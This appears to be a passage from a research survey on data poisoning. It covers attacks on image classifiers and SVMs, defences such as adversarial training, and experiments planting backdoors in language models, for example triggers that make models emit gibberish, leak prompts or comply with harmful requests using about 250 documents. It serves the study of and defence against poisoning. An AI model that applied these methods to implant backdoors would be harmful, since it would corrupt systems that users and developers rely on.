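The attack of Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines also uses a wrong label, but calculates where to place the mislabelled point. It relies on implicit differentiation, which the one-number example can illustrate. With a poisoned point at $p$, the mean $m$ of class A satisfies

$$(m-0)+(m-1)+(m-2)+(m-p)=0$$

This equation must stay true as $p$ changes, so differentiating it with respect to $p$ gives $4\,dm/dp - 1 = 0$. Moving the poison by 1 therefore moves the mean by 1/4 and the threshold by 1/8, which the attacker can calculate without retraining.

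A support vector machine draws the boundary that best separates two classes, and only the training points on or within a margin around that boundary affect it. The points exactly on the margin satisfy equations like the one above. Biggio and colleagues differentiate these equations with respect to the poison's position, solve the resulting linear system, and move the poison in the direction that most increases the error on validation data. They assume that the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, that training finds the exact optimum, and that each step is too small to change which points lie on the margin.

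In "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines", each attack started from a copied digit with its label flipped. As the attack adjusted the pixels of a 7 labelled as a 1, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. The optimised digits raised the classifier's error far more than flipping the labels alone.

Influence functions extend the idea to any model whose training has reached a smooth minimum. In the form given by *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), increasing the weight of training example $i$ by a small amount $\epsilon_i$ changes the parameters at the rate

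$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon_i} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta^*}(x_i), y_i)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the training example $x_i$ pushes the parameters. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, measures how strongly the training set as a whole limits movement in each direction. An attacker can calculate how changes to the pixels of $x_i$ would shift the trained parameters, then alter those pixels to raise the loss on a target image. The calculation assumes that the victim's training ends near the same minimum and that the poison shifts that minimum only slightly.

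For a large network, $H$ is too big to store. Koh and Liang introduced this attack in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) and applied it to a victim who retrains only the last layer of an existing network. This is a form of transfer learning, a common way to build a classifier from little data. That layer has 2,048 weights, so $H$ takes up about 17 megabytes. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 57% of targets when the task was to tell dogs from fish.

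### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues avoided the training problem altogether. Let $h(x)$ be the output of a network's second-to-last layer, which represents the image as a list of features. The attacker picks a target image $t$, which the victim will meet later, and a base image $b$ from the class into which $t$ should fall. The poison is the solution of

$$\min_x\; \|h(x)-h(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

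where $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the base image. It might look like a dog, and carry the correct label "dog", while having almost the same features as a particular fish. When the victim trains the last layer to call the poison a dog, the boundary moves and usually takes the fish with it.

The method assumes that the attacker knows $h$ and that the victim's training leaves $h$ unchanged. On the dog-and-fish task, with only the last layer retrained, the attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets, using a single poisoned image for each. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. In this task, the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

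A single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained every layer, because the early layers learned to distinguish it from the target and its features moved back among those of its own class. To prevent this, the attackers overlaid a copy of the target at 30% opacity on 50 different base images. On CIFAR-10, this caused a small network to classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials, with about 0.1% of the training set poisoned. The victim still started from a pretrained network and trained it for only ten more epochs, or passes through the data.

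### Unrolled training and gradient matching

A more direct approach is to simulate part of the victim's training and trace the gradient back through it. A 2017 paper tried this with between 60 and 200 training steps. The attack worked against simple models but not deep networks, and the paper concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms.

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, got better results by looking ahead only two steps. From parameters $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

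$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0, P), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1, P)$$

and then adjusts the poison $P$ to lower the loss of $\theta_2$ on the target image with the attacker's chosen label. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. Poison made against one network worked only on that network at that stage of training. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 networks at different stages and regularly restarted them from new random parameters. The attacker needs the training data but not the victim's random seed.

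MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch. Making 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images for a six-layer network took about six hours on one graphics processor. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this took as much computation as nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, enough to train about 44 networks for 200 epochs each.

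Geiping and colleagues replaced the simulation with a condition on gradients. If the attacker could add the target $t$ to the training set with the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, training would lower the loss on that pair. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter correctly labelled images so that they push the parameters in the same direction:

$$\min_{P\in\Phi}\; 1-\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(t),y_{\text{adv}}),\ \sum_{(x,y)\in P}\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x),y)\Big)$$

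The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the angle between the target's gradient and the full training gradient is below 90 degrees, a small enough training step also lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. The attacker calculates the cosine for a single trained network, using only the poisoned images. The attack assumes that the victim uses the same architecture and that the gradients stay aligned at other parameter values. The alignment lasted throughout the training run that Geiping and colleagues measured.

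On ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts, MetaPoison in 42.5%, and a version of feature collision in 1.25%. Each attack altered 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps. The success rates are averages over ten targets, with eight newly trained networks for each.

In the same experiments, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim trained with data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting and flipping images. Simulating those shifts and flips while making the poison raised the rate back to 91%.

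On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images by at most eight steps fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. The 80% is a rough estimate, because the ImageNet experiments used ten targets and trained just one network for each. Making the poison took less than four hours on one processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. Even with larger changes to the images, the attack worked in only one of five runs against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model of undisclosed design on a customer's data.

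Indiscriminate clean-label attacks have needed to alter much more of the training data. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) trained a second network to generate faint noise for every image in the training set. On CIFAR-10, changing pixel values by about eight steps out of 255 reduced the victim's accuracy on clean test images from 77% to 29%. The victim had learned to classify images by the noise instead of the picture. Given the noise alone, such networks recovered the correct labels 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. Few outsiders could alter a whole training set, but Feng and colleagues also had in mind data owners, who could add the noise before releasing their data so that nobody can train a good model on it. Cinà and colleagues still consider it an open question whether indiscriminate poisoning can seriously damage deep networks in practice.

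### The same attacks under common conditions

These papers used different networks, targets and limits. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the results depended on those choices. It examined four clean-label attacks. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, target single images. Convex polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons. The other two are backdoors. The clean-label backdoor distorts images with an adversarial perturbation before adding a small patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives ordinary-looking images features close to those of images that contain the patch, so the patch never appears in the training data.

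Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting, then changed one condition at a time. Most success rates come from 100 trials with randomly chosen targets, so chance alone can easily shift them by about five percentage points.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original setting | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
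| Standard image processing, augmentation and training algorithm | 51% | 12% (19% in the main text) | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning on different datasets | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's architecture differs from the attacker's | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Mirror image of the target | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

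Two of the figures match the baseline because the original settings already met the condition. Convex polytope used ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor used different architectures for the attacker and the victim.

The 8/255 limit restricts the attacker, so lower success under it is unsurprising. It was still a fair test of attacks that the original papers described as clean-label, since some of their poisons were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat. The other drops damage the original claims more, because most of them come from things an ordinary developer would do anyway. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of a variant of AlexNet, an older design that few developers would now choose. The mirror-image test matters for attacks on physical objects, because a camera rarely captures them from exactly the angle the attacker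 planned for.

Stating a poisoning budget as a percentage of the training set, as is usual, can also mislead unless the size of the dataset is given. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%.

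They then proposed a benchmark that fixed the targets, training methods and limits on the attacker. In its CIFAR-10 test of training from scratch, the attacker may change each pixel in 500 of the 50,000 images by up to 8/255. Gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time on average. The other five attacks, including an improved version of convex polytope called Bullseye Polytope, each succeeded less than 3% of the time. Gradient matching's success rate ranged from 45% on ResNet-18, the network available to the attacker, to 8% on an older design called VGG11. Geiping and colleagues later raised their average on this test to about 41% by using six networks of three designs to make the poison.

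No attack had the highest success rate in every setting. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time in transfer learning on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the victim's network, but only 8.5% of the time when the attacker did not. It also outperformed gradient matching, 44% to 32%, when the victim trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. That comparison used only 25 trials, so the ranking could be due to chance.

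The reproductions confirm that the attacks in the earlier papers are possible. But the success rates those papers reported were poor estimates of the danger to a typical developer and were of little use for comparing the attacks. The benchmark did not cover backdoors that use mislabelled images and a visible trigger, so it doesn't show that such backdoors are fragile.

Few researchers seem to have adopted a shared benchmark for poisoning attacks. The leaderboard that Schwarzschild and colleagues set up is open to new entries but lists only the six attacks from their paper, whereas RobustBench became a standard test for evasion. One reason may be that a full entry on the poisoning leaderboard takes a lot of work, requiring 100 poisoned datasets and a trained model for each.

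### What a result costs

An illustration with CIFAR-10 shows the difference in computation. Count one pass as running one image through the network and calculating a gradient.

- **Evasion.** Twenty gradient steps on each of 10,000 test images take 200,000 passes through a fixed model. They produce 10,000 outcomes, at 20 passes each.
- **Targeted poisoning.** Training one network on 50,000 images for 200 epochs takes 10 million passes, or 50 times as many, and shows only whether one target was misclassified. A hundred trials take a billion passes, not counting the work of making the poison.
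- **A backdoor.** Training again takes 10 million passes, but the experimenter can then add the trigger to all 10,000 test images. That works out at about 1,000 passes per outcome.

Repeated trials are necessary because success varies with the random seed and some targets are much easier than others. If an attack works half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 16 percentage points after 10 trials and 5 points after 100. The backdoor's 10,000 outcomes all come from a single network, so they don't capture variation between seeds, but training ten networks to measure that variation would take a tenth of the computation of the targeted experiment.

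The comparison favours evasion less in research on defences. Under the same assumptions, adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack would take 110 million passes, because each image needs ten passes for the attack and one for the training step. But once someone has trained such a model, anyone can download and attack it, whereas testing a new poisoning attack requires training new victim models.

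The computation needed to train networks has limited the scale of poisoning experiments. Shafahi and colleagues tested 1,099 targets when only the last layer needed training, but ran 30 trials per setting when every layer did. They chose a small network for those trials because they had to retrain it hundreds of times. Schwarzschild and colleagues reduced their TinyImageNet test from 100 trials to 25 so that researchers with modest resources could run it.

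### How far cost and fragility explain the smaller literature

The explanation is convincing for clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch. These attacks are the closest counterpart to the invisible image changes studied in evasion research, and none worked on deep networks until MetaPoison in April 2020. Carlini's list of evasion papers had passed 1,000 by then. Earlier researchers had no effective poisoning method of this kind to build on, and they had to train a network each time they tested a new one.

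Researchers probably would not have avoided poisoning just because the attacks were fragile. Many defences against evasion were fragile too, and breaking them became a productive line of research. But researchers could show that such a defence failed by running a better attack on an existing model. To show that a poisoning attack fails under realistic conditions, Schwarzschild and colleagues needed 100 trials for almost every entry in the table, and they had to retrain for each trial.

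Neither reason explains well why research on backdoors started slowly. From 2017 onwards, researchers knew how to plant a backdoor with few resources, and measuring the result took little more than one training run. Yet in Abad and colleagues' count, papers on backdoor defences stayed rare until 2020 and then multiplied. The basic attack had not become much easier by then, although computing had become cheaper. The resources an experiment requires therefore seem to better explain which kinds of poisoning researchers studied than why they turned to poisoning later than to evasion.

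## Experiments that run or combine both attacks

Most experiments on evasion and poisoning use different models, datasets and budgets, so their success rates are a poor basis for comparing the two attacks. Fewer studies include both attacks in one experiment, or test whether a method developed for one works for the other.

### Transfer between models

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) ran both attacks with the same algorithm, a version of projected gradient descent. The evasion attack raises the loss on the altered input, and the poisoning attack raises the trained model's loss on clean validation data. They optimised each attack against a surrogate model, without querying the target, and then measured the damage to the target.

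Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. If the attacker can move the input by a length $\varepsilon$, and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the best move against the surrogate is $\varepsilon \hat g/\|\hat g\|$. It raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos(\hat g, g)$$

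The size of the input gradient, $\|g\|$, depends only on the target. The cosine measures how closely the two models' gradients align. It is 1 for a white-box attacker, and a surrogate whose gradient is 60 degrees off achieves half the white-box increase. For poisoning, $g$ is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned point. Demontis and colleagues also measured how much a surrogate's loss varies when it is trained on different datasets, since an attack may exploit a weakness specific to one surrogate.

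The evasion tests used handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST and Android apps from the DREBIN collection, where the attacker could only add features to malware. The poisoning tests used the same digits and a set of celebrity faces. The models included support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Neural networks and random forests served only as targets in the poisoning tests, because no practical gradient-based poisoning attack of this kind existed for them. The poisoning tests were smaller, with 500 training digits rather than the 5,900 used for evasion.

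Regularisation helped against both attacks. White-box evasion with $\varepsilon$ = 1 raised the error of a weakly regularised linear support vector machine to 96%, but that of a strongly regularised one to only 19%. Poisoning 5% of the training data raised the error of the same two kinds of model to 30% and 6%, respectively. The weakly regularised models had larger input gradients, as expected from the formula.

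The best surrogate differed between the two attacks, however. For evasion at $\varepsilon$ = 2 on the digits, attacks made on the strongly regularised linear support vector machine caused an average error of 69% across targets, compared with 22% for the weakly regularised one. With 20% poison, the strongly regularised surrogate caused less error than the weakly regularised one, 6% compared with 11%. Demontis and colleagues advise evaders to use a smooth, strongly regularised surrogate and poisoners to match the target's regularisation, which requires poisoners to learn something about the target first. The evidence for the poisoning advice is weaker, since strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates also worked well against linear targets, and the level of regularisation made no significant difference on the faces.

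Alignment predicted well how much of an evasion attack's strength carried over to another model, with a correlation of 0.91 on digits and 0.69 on apps. For poisoning, the correlation was 0.31 on both datasets. The two attacks differed most on random forests, which misclassified about half of the digits under small evasion attacks made on other models but had an error of only 5–6% under 20% poisoning. A decision tree may depend on whether one pixel is barely above zero, so a tiny change to the input can cross that threshold.

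More recent work supports the advice to evaders. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on ordinarily trained models, especially when the target is also adversarially trained.

### Adversarial examples as training data

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) poisoned neural networks by solving an evasion problem instead of the bilevel problem. They trained one network on clean CIFAR-10 images, then ran 250 steps of PGD against it on every training image, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The altered images kept their original labels. A ResNet-18 trained on them from scratch classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after training on clean data and 10% for random guessing. Four other architectures, which the attacker had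 not used, reached 6–11%. In the same comparison, accuracy was 31.1% with noise from Feng and colleagues' generator, which takes days of computation to train.

The explanation is that the perturbations contain features of the wrong class. Suppose the attack alters a picture of a dog until the first network classifies it as a cat. The picture then contains faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats, but its label is still "dog". A new network trained on such pictures learns to associate those patterns with dogs, so it labels clean cats as dogs.

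Several results support this account. The poisoned ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of the altered training images but classified only 6.16% of the clean originals correctly. It confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had confused. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each altered image with the first network's wrong answer, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%, so distortion alone does not explain the damage. On ImageNet, an attack that pushed every image of a class towards the same wrong class cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%. An attack without that pairing cut it only to 36.63%.

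Like Feng and colleagues' noise, the attack depends on altering nearly all the data. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, the network reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly more than the 82.30% it reached when trained on the clean tenth alone. The poisoned images therefore added little, but they did no harm. Someone who controls all the examples of one class can do more damage. In a face-recognition test, altering only certain people's photographs reduced accuracy on those people from 86% to 8%. This makes the method better suited to the data owners Feng and colleagues had in mind than to outsiders.

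### Ordinary adversarial training as a defence

Koh and colleagues wrote in 2018 that adversarial training has no analogue against poisoning. For poison that changes each image only slightly, the ordinary version turns out to work. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, gave a short proof. If the attacker moved each training image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ to get $x'$, then $x$ also lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$. The worst loss in the neighbourhood of $x'$ is therefore at least as large as the loss on $x$:

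$$L(f_\theta(x),y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'+\delta),y)$$

Adversarial training on the poisoned images lowers the right-hand side, which limits the loss on clean images that the defender has never seen. The inequality holds for any poison within the budget, including adaptive poison. But it requires the defender's $\varepsilon$ to be at least as large as the attacker's, and it gives useful protection only if training makes the right-hand side small.

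In tests on CIFAR-10 with six attacks limited to 8/255, ordinary training gave between 9% and 61% accuracy, and adversarial training gave 83–87%. One attack just added a fixed random pattern to all the images of each class, which took about six seconds. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to 10%.

The main drawback is the usual loss of accuracy when the training data is not poisoned. In the same tests, adversarial training on clean data lowered accuracy from 94.62% to 85.18%. The loss can be much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Few developers would accept such a loss to defend against an attack they have no reason to expect.

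Attackers have since found ways to weaken the defence. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes an attack called EntF, which gives images from different classes shared features and can harm adversarially trained models even when the defender's budget matches the attacker's. The inequality still holds, but if the classes overlap enough, no classifier can make the worst-case loss small, so the bound offers no useful protection. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its altered data reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original data. Some of that gap is probably due to the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

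### Training on simulated poison

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, built a closer analogue for targeted poisoning. At each training step, the defender:

1. splits the batch at random, so that about three quarters of the images play the part of poison and the rest play the part of targets;
2. chooses a wrong label for the targets;
3. runs five steps of gradient matching on the "poison" images, with that label as the attacker's goal;
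4. trains the network on both groups with their correct labels.

The defender doesn't need clean data or any knowledge of the real target. Gradient matching, an attack developed after Koh and colleagues made their claim, makes the simulation computationally feasible.

The defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% and that of MetaPoison from 69.5% to 10% on networks trained from scratch. Where possible, the attacker adapted to the defence by training a surrogate network under it. Training against gradient matching also helped against other attacks, and cut the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate from 56% to 3%. Each result comes from only 20 trials, and an attack with a true success rate of up to about 14% could plausibly fail in all 20. The defence's designers also devised the adaptive attacks, and many defences against evasion looked strong until other researchers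 attacked them.

Geiping and colleagues compared costs in a setting where the victim retrained only the last layer and the attacker used Bullseye Polytope:

| Training method | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Training on simulated poison | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |

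The tailored method preserved much more accuracy than adversarial training, though it took about as long. A filter that removed suspicious images did better than either. No attacks succeeded and accuracy did not fall, but the experimenters had given the filter the exact number of poisoned images.

The approach was less successful against backdoors with a visible patch. Searching for the worst patch during training took six hours and lowered the success rate of a noise-patterned trigger only from 70% to 63%. Pasting in pieces of other training images worked better, lowering it to 26% with no extra training time.

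Koh and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad. Methods similar to adversarial training can defend against poison that consists of small changes to correctly labelled images, but neither method offers a comparable defence against an attacker who can insert new examples with any content and label.

### Whether robustness to evasion makes backdoors easier to plant

Adversarial training can also make poisoning more effective. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) added a small patch to some training images of one class and left the labels unchanged. This is a weak backdoor attack, because the network can learn the class from the rest of the image and so relies little on the patch. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same poisoned data.

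| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under evasion | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Even a one-pixel trigger succeeded 69.8% of the time on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 31.1% on the ordinary one. A method that certifies robustness to evasion also made triggers more successful.

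Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns, which small perturbations can erase, and makes it rely more on conspicuous features, such as a patch that always appears with the same label. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because adversarial training also strengthened a subtler trigger that only removed the blue from a small region. NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2020) recommended the narrower claim that robust models tend to pick up triggers consistent with the class in which they appear. The harm could be reversed with a known repair method, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack's success from 99.9% to 0%.

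*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the effect but showed that it depends on the type and size of the training perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a patch backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time when perturbations were limited to 12/255. At 16/255 it almost never succeeded, but accuracy on clean images dropped to about 70%. Training against attacks that shift pixels slightly, instead of changing their values, cut the patch's success from 100% to 3% and kept accuracy at 84%. Triggers blended faintly into the whole image could still work after this spatial training, but ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 cut the success of one of them from 98% to 5%.

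Since a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. The average success rate of seven backdoor attacks fell from 97% to 2.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell further, from about 76% to 56%, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time.

Later results are also mixed. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises the experimental literature as showing that robustness to some evasion attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors. But in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), adversarial training kept a backdoor's success rate at 0–5% at poisoning levels where the rate was 100% with ordinary training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested a backdoor called Grond, whose trigger is a kind of adversarial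 perturbation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made three architectures more robust to evasion but did not lower Grond's success rate.

The trade-off therefore holds for some combinations of trigger and training, but not all. Adversarial training seems to help when its perturbations disrupt the trigger, and to do harm when they remove competing features but leave the trigger intact. Grond shows that adversarial training can fail to protect against a trigger that resembles its perturbations.

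### What carries over from evasion

Test-time attack methods also work well for poisoning. PGD produced stronger indiscriminate poison than several methods designed for the purpose, with far less computation. Training against a simulated attacker also works as a defence against poisoning if the simulation matches the poison. This weakens the argument that poisoning received less attention because researchers had no counterpart to their main defence against evasion. They had working versions by 2021, although these reduce accuracy and protect against only some kinds of poison.

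Measurements carry over much less from one attack to the other. The surrogate that works best for evasion can be a poor choice for poisoning, random forests can be vulnerable to one attack and robust to the other, and a model with high robust accuracy may be unusually easy to backdoor. Developers therefore cannot infer a model's exposure to poisoning from the much larger body of evasion results, and they need to test new training methods against both attacks.

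## Experiments on poisoning language models

Adding clean data weakened the poison in the one-number classifier because the classifier averaged all its training data. Experiments since 2024 have largely found that clean data does not weaken simple backdoors in language models this way, even though the models train on trillions of tokens and an attacker can write only a tiny part of them. The results are less clear for more harmful behaviours.

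### Where untrusted data enters

Language models are trained in stages, and each stage can take in data from people the developer doesn't know. Pretraining uses a huge amount of text, mostly copied from the public web, where anyone can publish. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, which may come from contractors, public datasets or other models. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer.

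Pretraining text is the easiest training data for an outsider to tamper with, but later training may undo what the model learned from it. Fine-tuning examples and preference ratings shape the finished model more directly. However, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often check this data by hand, which nobody can do for a whole pretraining corpus.

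### Poison as a percentage

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in the pretraining data survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and let an attacker write 0.1% of those tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers and gave them preference training, using clean data both times.

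Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger made the models produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and this attack also worked when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. Another trigger made the models repeat the text of their prompt, which might be confidential. The third attack had no trigger and made the models favour one product over another or prefer a false statement to a true one. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not persist.

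Such budgets grow with the corpus. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, 0.1% is ten billion tokens, or about six million documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the data, larger models would be safer because they train on more text. Zhang and colleagues could not test whether attackers need a fixed share or a fixed number of tokens, because all their models trained on the same amount of text.

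### Seventy-two pretrained models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much.

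Each of these eight combinations was tried with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions in the training data. Training three models with different random seeds for each of the 24 resulting setups gave 72 models.

A poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. If the backdoor works, the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity:

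$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the tokens of the output, and $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

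The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. The table gives approximate results for the models trained on the standard amount of text. These results come from charts published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
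|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet its backdoor was at least as strong. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for the four model sizes mostly overlapped.

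Model size and the amount of clean text increased together in this comparison, so larger models' ability to learn more from each example might have made up for the dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual text help to separate the two effects. At both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents across this fourfold range of clean text, so dilution had little effect within it. Anthropic's charts also suggest that larger models needed slightly fewer poisoned documents. The backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 in the smallest model and 100 to 125 in the two largest.

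A probable reason for the lack of dilution is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the poison.

### Switching languages, and fine-tuning

Producing gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. To avoid pretraining from scratch, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

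Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's parameters once per batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in a few batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered through the corpus, so the attack would need fewer of them.

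For fine-tuning, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, and a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. On that model, the German backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000.

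According to a formula fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. Other formulas could fit the results as well.

The learning rate, or size of each training step, had a much larger effect. Dividing it by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore means the number hardly depends on the amount of clean data, though it still depends on the behaviour and on how the developer trains the model.

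Clean training after the last poisoned example weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged. In Llama, about 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples brought the success rate close to zero. Backdoors are harder to remove this way when the poison is spread throughout training, because some of it appears near the end.

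### How the change of measure affects the threat

Poisoning 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, but they succeeded with 250. If the required number stays constant as corpora grow, the attack gets easier, because there are more pages where someone could plant the same 250 documents. This weakens one proposed reason why poisoning has been neglected, that few attackers could control enough data to matter.

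The results of the two experiments are closer when measured in tokens than as percentages of the training data. The smallest amount of poisoned data with which Zhang and colleagues succeeded was 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens, while the 250 documents total 420,000 tokens. The choice between a percentage and an absolute count matters mostly when someone extrapolates to the far larger corpora of commercial models.

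Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen page into the training set, not the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. This is a reasonable point about access, but the experiments did not test whether one very long document works as well as 250 separate ones.

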